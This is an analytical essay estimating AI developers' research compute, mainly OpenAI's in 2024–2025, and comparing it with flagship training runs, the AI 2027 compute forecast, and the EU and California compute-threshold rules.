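OpenAI is the only company with public estimates of research compute for two consecutive years and some evidence about its flagship training run in each. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Its flagship runs very likely got smaller over that period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

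At the central estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5's final run, OpenAI spent about $13 on research compute in 2024 for every dollar spent on that run. If GPT-5's run cost no more, the figure for 2025 was at least $23. This increase, by a factor of at least 1.8, depends less on GPT-4.5's exact cost than on the research spending figures, which are uncertain. The $9 billion for research compute in 2025 is a projection from September of that year, and if OpenAI spread its 2024 research cost over four years instead of two, the 2024 total would be $7 billion and the increase only a factor of 1.3.

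The smaller run resulted from new methods for training models to reason. Until 2024, most language models took about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The new methods made post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI illustrates this by comparing a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to one that uses the new methods and needs only $20 million of pretraining with the same post-training budget.

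OpenAI could have applied these post-training methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because the experiments would have taken too much time and compute while competitors were pressing it to release something. If this is right, the time and compute needed for experiments limited the size of the flagship. Post-training methods apparently needed testing on large models, where every test uses a lot of compute, so OpenAI chose a smaller model and could run more tests. This fits better with the view that researchers need a certain number of near-frontier experiments than with the view that small tests are enough.

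The overhead ratio is also harder to interpret in this case because some of the increase came from OpenAI shrinking the flagship to keep the experiments affordable. A high ratio normally suggests that a company ran a lot of experiments for its flagship.

Other companies also trained relatively small flagships. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even as companies kept building data centers. Research compute could therefore grow relative to final runs. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, which would lower the ratio of research to final-run compute again unless research compute rose just as fast.

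None of this gives OpenAI's final-run share for the whole of 2025, since that also depends on all the other models it trained.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), an April 2025 supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how a leading AI company would divide its compute. It projects that experiments will become the largest single use of research compute by the end of 2027. Dean called these estimates exploratory, "a best guess not an informed forecast". The table gives his percentages of the company's total compute. The last column is the final-run share they imply if all his "training runs" count as final runs.

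| Period | Training runs | Synthetic data | Research experiments | Running AI researchers | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 20% | 4% | 1% | 62% |
| 2025 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| 2026 | 40% | 20% | 6% | 4% | 57% |
| Early 2027 | 30% | 27% | 14% | 6% | 39% |
| Late 2027 | 20% | 22% | 35% | 6% | 24% |

Dean expects training runs to use 27 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2024, but his figures for experiments grow about 300-fold. His reason is close to Tadepalli's. Once AI does most of the research work, ideas are plentiful and compute to test them is scarce. He gives the AIs doing the research only 6 percent of compute because running more of them would take chips away from their experiments.

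The forecast has done well on total compute. Dean's figures imply that the leading company would have 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the winter of 2025–26, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, apparently at the end of 2025. His figures also imply $8.5 billion of research compute in 2025, close to the $9 billion projected for OpenAI. He expected research to take 70 percent of all compute in 2026, and Downing's estimate for Anthropic is at least two thirds.

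Dean's numbers for the split within research have held up badly. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, compared with Dean's 62 percent. If experiments use chips less efficiently, the final runs' share of FLOP could be higher, perhaps 18 or 24 percent, but that is still far below Dean's figure. Some of the gap must come from differing definitions, because Dean may count training that never led to a released model. But the runs he describes for 2024 don't add up to 40 percent of OpenAI's compute. A pretraining run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 12 percent of his total for the year, and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on 100,000 chips would be another 8 percent.

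If Denain and Wu are right, OpenAI's final-run share in 2024 was already lower than the share Dean expected for the end of 2027. The experiments' share could still rise as he predicted, but from a different starting point. No public data can test that yet, since Anthropic's July 2026 measurements don't separate experiments from final runs. They do cover safety work, a smaller part of his forecast. Dean expected it to take 3 percent of internal research compute in 2026, excluding training runs, while Anthropic reported about 6 percent of all AI R&D.

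### Four causes and very few data points

At least four things have changed the overhead ratio, and in 2024 and 2025 they all changed at once.

The size of flagship runs has the most predictable effect on the overhead ratio, which falls as the runs grow unless spending on experiments grows as fast. A comparison between companies suggests that it does. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs cost about 18 times as much as Z.ai's, and that its other research cost 24 times as much. If OpenAI had spent only what Z.ai did on other research, its ratio would have been 0.4 instead of 9.4. This is fairly strong evidence against a fixed research budget, though the two companies differ in much more than the size of their models.

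Customer demand can raise or lower the ratio. A model that serves hundreds of millions of people should be cheap to run, which favors a smaller flagship and a higher ratio. But developers often train small models on much more data to improve them, which makes the final run bigger and lowers the ratio. Epoch AI mentions serving costs as one possible reason for GPT-5's size but says it isn't clear how much they mattered.

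Reinforcement learning probably raised the ratio at first, when developers were trying many ways to do it and the final runs were short. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute is growing tenfold every four months. As the final reinforcement learning runs get longer, they add to the flagship's compute and should bring the ratio down.

AI-run research can raise the ratio only if the developer finds compute for the extra experiments, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that this has been difficult. For OpenAI in 2025, AI-run research was probably a minor factor compared with reinforcement learning and the smaller flagship run.

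Two years of data from OpenAI aren't enough to separate these causes. If GPT-5's final run cost half as much as GPT-4.5's, research compute spending per dollar spent on the flagship run rose by a factor of 3.6, with a factor of 2 coming from the smaller run and 1.8 from the larger research budget. Reinforcement learning and customer demand could each have contributed to both changes, and any mixture of these causes fits the two data points equally well.

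A useful data series would follow one company through several flagship runs and separately report the compute used for pretraining experiments, reinforcement learning experiments and work by AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes measures of agent usage and of research experiments, but the number of experiments can't be converted into compute without their size. A thousand experiments would use 1 percent of a flagship run's compute if each were a hundred-thousandth of its size, and 100 times its compute if each were a tenth of its size.

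## Estimating a developer's total research compute

Developers rarely publish their total research compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. A bottom-up estimate starts with the compute used for final training runs and scales it up to include the rest of the research compute. A top-down estimate starts with all the company's chips and narrows down to the useful computation they did for research.

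### The two methods step by step

For the bottom-up method, first estimate the compute for each final run in the period. Then add them up, counting any base model they share only once, and multiply by a total multiplier:

research compute = sum of final runs × total multiplier

For the top-down method, estimate the average number of chips the developer had during the period and multiply by the number of hours to get chip-hours. Multiply by the share used for research, then convert to FLOP:

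research compute = average chips × hours × research share × peak FLOP per second × 3,600 × utilization

Utilization here is the useful arithmetic that all the research chips did, as a fraction of what they could have done running at full speed the whole time. Because this includes idle time, it is lower than the MFU of a single well-run job.

The accuracy of the bottom-up method depends on the flagship estimate and the multiplier, while the weakest input to the top-down method is usually utilization. Agreement between the two results supports both estimates, as long as the multiplier wasn't derived from the developer's research spending. Denain and Wu calculated OpenAI's multiplier from that spending, so multiplying the same final runs by it returns the original spending figure.

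### Where the older multiplier of 1.2 to 4 came from

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. They needed this multiplier to estimate the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4. It covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They based it on four pieces of evidence:

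| Evidence | What it covers | Implied total multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | The smaller versions of the model | At least 1.14 |
| Meta's AI infrastructure | A 1:2 split between experiments and training | 1.5 |
| OPT-175B (2022) | The developers' own estimate of total cost | About 2 |
| BLOOM (2022) | All the project's energy, 37 percent of it for the final run | 2.7 |

The GPT-3 figure is a minimum because it leaves out failures and other experiments. Meta's figure is probably too low as well, since its "training" includes some tuning and retraining. Cottier and colleagues chose the upper limit of 4 because a developer could plausibly need several large experiments before the final run. They didn't base it on any of these cases.

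Later figures for whole companies are higher, at 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI, mainly because they include research that doesn't belong to any released model. They are also ratios of spending, not FLOP. If a dollar spent on experiments buys half as many useful FLOP as a dollar spent on final runs, the three multipliers fall to 2.7, 4.6 and 5.7, which puts MiniMax inside the older range and Z.ai only slightly above it.

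Development has probably also become more compute-heavy. GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM came before developers used much synthetic data or reinforcement learning for reasoning. OPT-175B was also an attempt to replicate GPT-3, so its developers could skip some exploration. Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6 is above the older range, even though it covers only one project and not all of a company's research.

### Which multiplier to use

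The right multiplier depends on the question, and so does the compute it should multiply.

| Question | What to multiply | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it take to develop one model? | That model's final run | 1.5 to 6 | Early OLMo models and SmolLM3 at the low end, Olmo 3 at the high end |
| How much research compute did a company use in a year? | All its final runs for that year | 4 to 10 in dollars, about 3 to 6 in FLOP | MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI |
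| What would it take a follower to repeat a published recipe? | The follower's own final run | 1.2 to 2 | SmolLM3's restart and debugging at the low end, OPT-175B at the high end |
| What would it take a follower to match a result without the recipe? | The follower's own final run | 1.5 to 6 | As for developing one model |

DeepSeek-V3's final run cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Based on the first row, developing the model took $8 million to $33 million of compute. Another developer with the complete recipe and equally efficient chips could reproduce the model for about $7 million to $11 million.

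The two ranges for followers are the least certain. They also apply to the follower's own run, which may be much smaller than the leader's if chips or training methods have improved since.

### OpenAI in 2025, from the top down

OpenAI is the best company to test because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these capacities to chip counts using the power draw of Nvidia's servers and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. It estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending was 1.64 million.

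The year-end figure can't be used for the whole year because OpenAI had only about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the start, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the number of chips grew at a steady percentage rate, the average was

(1.74 − 0.386) / ln(1.74 / 0.386) ≈ 0.9 million

Growth in a straight line would give 1.06 million.

Epoch AI estimates that half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, about $8 billion, went to research and development. Half of 0.9 million chips running all year (8,760 hours) would provide 3.9 billion H100-hours. At $2 an hour, those would cost $7.9 billion, which is close to that estimate. This is a good check on the number of chips, which Epoch AI derived from power rather than spending.

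The estimate below converts H100-hours to FLOP using the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, because MFU is usually measured against that peak. The 16-bit peak is half the 8-bit peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI doesn't estimate how heavily OpenAI uses its chips. An average utilization of 17 percent is consistent with the earlier assumption that experiments are half as efficient as final runs. If final runs take 10 percent of chip-hours at 30 percent utilization and everything else runs at 15 percent, the average is 16.5 percent. The ranges for research share and utilization are based on judgment.

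| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Average H100-equivalents | 900,000 | 650,000 to 1.13 million |
| Hours | 8,760 | |
| Research share | 50% | 40 to 60% |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | |
| Utilization | 17% | 10 to 30% |
| **Research compute** | **2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP** | **1.2 to 4.6 × 10²⁷** |

To combine the ranges, express each one as a factor f, so that it runs from the central value divided by f to the central value times f. If the errors are independent,

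(ln f for the total)² = sum of (ln f)² for the inputs

The factors are about 1.3 for the number of chips, 1.2 for the research share and 1.7 for utilization. Another factor of 1.16 allows for uneven growth during the year. Together they give 1.9.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the utilization rate used to convert H100-hours to FLOP. Before that conversion, the estimate is 3.9 billion H100-hours, uncertain by a factor of about 1.45 in either direction. This is the better figure for someone who only wants to know how much hardware OpenAI's research occupied.

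### OpenAI in 2025, from the bottom up

The bottom-up estimate is much weaker because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5, its flagship of 2025. However, GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's central values for GPT-4.5's cluster and training time, with an assumed MFU of 30 percent, give

63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

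The lower limit comes from assuming that GPT-5 took at least as much compute as GPT-4. Llama 3's flagship took about twice as much as GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The midpoint between the lower and upper limits on a logarithmic scale is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. That is at the upper end of what Epoch AI found for most leading models since GPT-4.

The other models OpenAI released alongside GPT-4.5, including GPT-4o and Sora Turbo, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges. The estimate for 2025 assumes that all the final runs together took twice as much compute as GPT-5 alone. This is a guess, so the estimate's range is wide.

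The multiplier is OpenAI's from 2024. In FLOP terms it is 5.7, rounded here to 6. The range of 3 to 12 allows for uncertainty about the cost of GPT-4.5 and the efficiency of experiments, which could be anywhere from a third that of final runs to equal to it.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's final run | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| All final runs relative to GPT-5 | 2 | 1.25 to 3.2 |
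| Total multiplier in FLOP | 6 | 3 to 12 |
| **Research compute** | **7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP** | **1.8 × 10²⁶ to 3.1 × 10²⁷** |

### Why the top-down result is three times higher

The two ranges overlap between 1.2 and 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the estimates don't contradict each other. But the central values differ by a factor of three, most likely because a multiplier from 2024 was too low for 2025.

During 2024, OpenAI's stock of chips grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents, averaging 214,000, and 74 percent of its compute spending went to research. At the same utilization, the top-down method gives 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of research compute for that year. OpenAI's research compute therefore grew about 2.8 times from 2024 to 2025, while the compute for its final runs fell from 2.4 × 10²⁶ to perhaps 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The multiplier would have risen from 3.5 to 19.

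The multiplier of 19 is only as reliable as the guess about GPT-5's training compute. If GPT-5 used nearly as much compute as GPT-4.5, the same calculation gives a multiplier of 6, and the two methods agree. If it used no more than GPT-4, the multiplier is about 60. Low utilization could also explain the difference between the methods, but OpenAI's average utilization would have to be around 5 percent, which seems too low for a company that spends $8 billion a year on research compute.

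The 2024 figures are also inconsistent. The top-down method gives a multiplier of 3.5, but the accounts give 5.7 after conversion to FLOP. Dividing OpenAI's total compute spending of $6.8 billion by the chip-hours it had available gives about $3.60 per H100-hour, well above the $2.12 used to price its final runs. OpenAI may have been renting older chips, which provide less computing power for the money, or the power figures may understate its fleet. Epoch AI's spending-based estimate for the end of 2024 is 506,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 384,000 from the power figures. If OpenAI paid $3.60 on average, final runs used about 16 percent of its research chip-hours in 2024 rather than 9.6 percent.

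For 2025, the top-down estimate deserves more weight because it uses a disclosed figure and is consistent with spending. The bottom-up estimate depends on the size of the flagship run, which could be three times larger or smaller than assumed.

### Errors that can double the answer

Applying the dollar multiplier of 10.4 to FLOP without converting it assumes that experiments use chips as efficiently as final runs do. The bottom-up estimate for 2025 would then be 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is closer to the top-down result. But under the same assumption, average utilization would be about 30 percent and the top-down result would rise to 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the gap would be as wide as before.

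Counting a shared base model more than once inflates the estimate of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built its early reasoning models, such as o1, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that the extra training used only 1 to 30 percent of the base models' compute. Counting GPT-4o's full 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP again for each of three reasoning models would add 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would then be 28 percent too high, and any estimate of total research compute made by multiplying that figure would also be too high.

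OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only part of that went to developing GPT-4.5. The model cost about $860 million to develop using Cottier and colleagues' median, or about $2.2 billion using Olmo 3's multiplier. The rest went to other models and to research that OpenAI may use for years.

Ignoring the lag between training and release can inflate the multiplier. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in early 2025. Comparing 2024 spending only with models released that year excludes GPT-4.5, which lowers spending on final runs from $480 million to around $90 million and raises the multiplier from about 10 to more than 50.

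OpenAI's fleet grew so fast that applying the year-end chip figure of 1.74 million to all of 2025 would nearly double the estimate. Also combining the 8-bit peak with a 16-bit utilization figure would double it again, to about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What counts toward legal compute thresholds

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. The EU amended the Act in 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes in a timeline updated that October. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports changes that postpone rules for high-risk AI systems. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules for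 general-purpose models.

The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but may leave out compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans". The guidelines aren't binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

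The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

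| Use of compute | EU threshold of 10²⁵ | California threshold of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Exploratory research, including small test runs | Need not count | Not listed |
| Failed training runs | Not named, but probably need not count if the developer reuses nothing | Not listed |
| Synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Counts | Not listed |
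| Failed synthetic data experiments | Need not count | Not listed |
| Synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Not listed |
| Training a larger model to distill from | Need not count | Not listed |
| Training reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not listed |
| Evaluations | Need not count | Not listed |

A scaling ladder almost certainly falls outside the EU count. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, which it says may come after smaller experimental runs. The exemption for experiments that people learn from could become harder to apply as AI agents do more of the research, because an agent might use an experiment's results to improve the next model without any person learning from them. The Commission says its list of exemptions may change as technology evolves.

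It is sensible to count only the part of a failed run's training that survives in the final model. Suppose a developer finds a bug after 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and starts again from scratch. The abandoned run probably need not count because it contributed no parameters to the final model, even though the developer learned something from it. If the developer instead resumes from a copy saved at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that 2 × 10²⁴ counts because the final model is built on it.

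SB 53 also appears to leave out experiments and failed runs, since neither is the original training run or a modification of the model. It is less clear whether the law counts compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate private synthetic data for it. Under the EU rules, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On a plain reading of Orrick's list, the California total is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the state's threshold.

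The EU also has a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data. One model can therefore have two different official compute totals under the same guidelines.

Developers may calculate the EU figure from parameters and tokens or from hardware. The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilization, as the top-down method does, but for a single model. The European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, so a model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

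### What a threshold on one model misses

At the central estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, OpenAI's research compute in 2025 was 24 times California's threshold of 10²⁶ and 240 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but that total doesn't affect whether any particular model is covered. GPT-5's assumed range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above the EU threshold but includes values below and above California's. A company could use 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on research and keep every model below California's threshold, while a much smaller developer with one run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered.

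This is reasonable if the aim is to judge a model, because a failed experiment doesn't make the released model more dangerous. But successful experiments can make a model much more capable without adding to its official total. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o using less than 10 percent more training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. The research needed to find o1's training method wouldn't count toward either threshold.

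Distillation creates a similar gap. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Under the EU guidelines, a developer can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so a distilled model can be far more capable than one would expect from its official compute figure.

The article suggests regulating developers as organizations, among other options. A threshold on total research compute would cover a company with a huge research program and modest final runs. But a follower that copies a leader's methods could build an equally capable model with much less total compute and fall below the threshold. Regulators would also have to separate Google's and Meta's research on advanced models from their work on advertising and recommendations, which Epoch AI had trouble doing in its estimates.

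A threshold on one model's training compute is also much easier to apply than one on a company's total research compute. Developers plan the compute for a large run in advance, and the European Commission expects them to estimate it before they start. No such figure exists for the total, and the best outside estimate for OpenAI could be off by a factor of about two in either direction. A rule based on the total would need verified records showing what each job was for.
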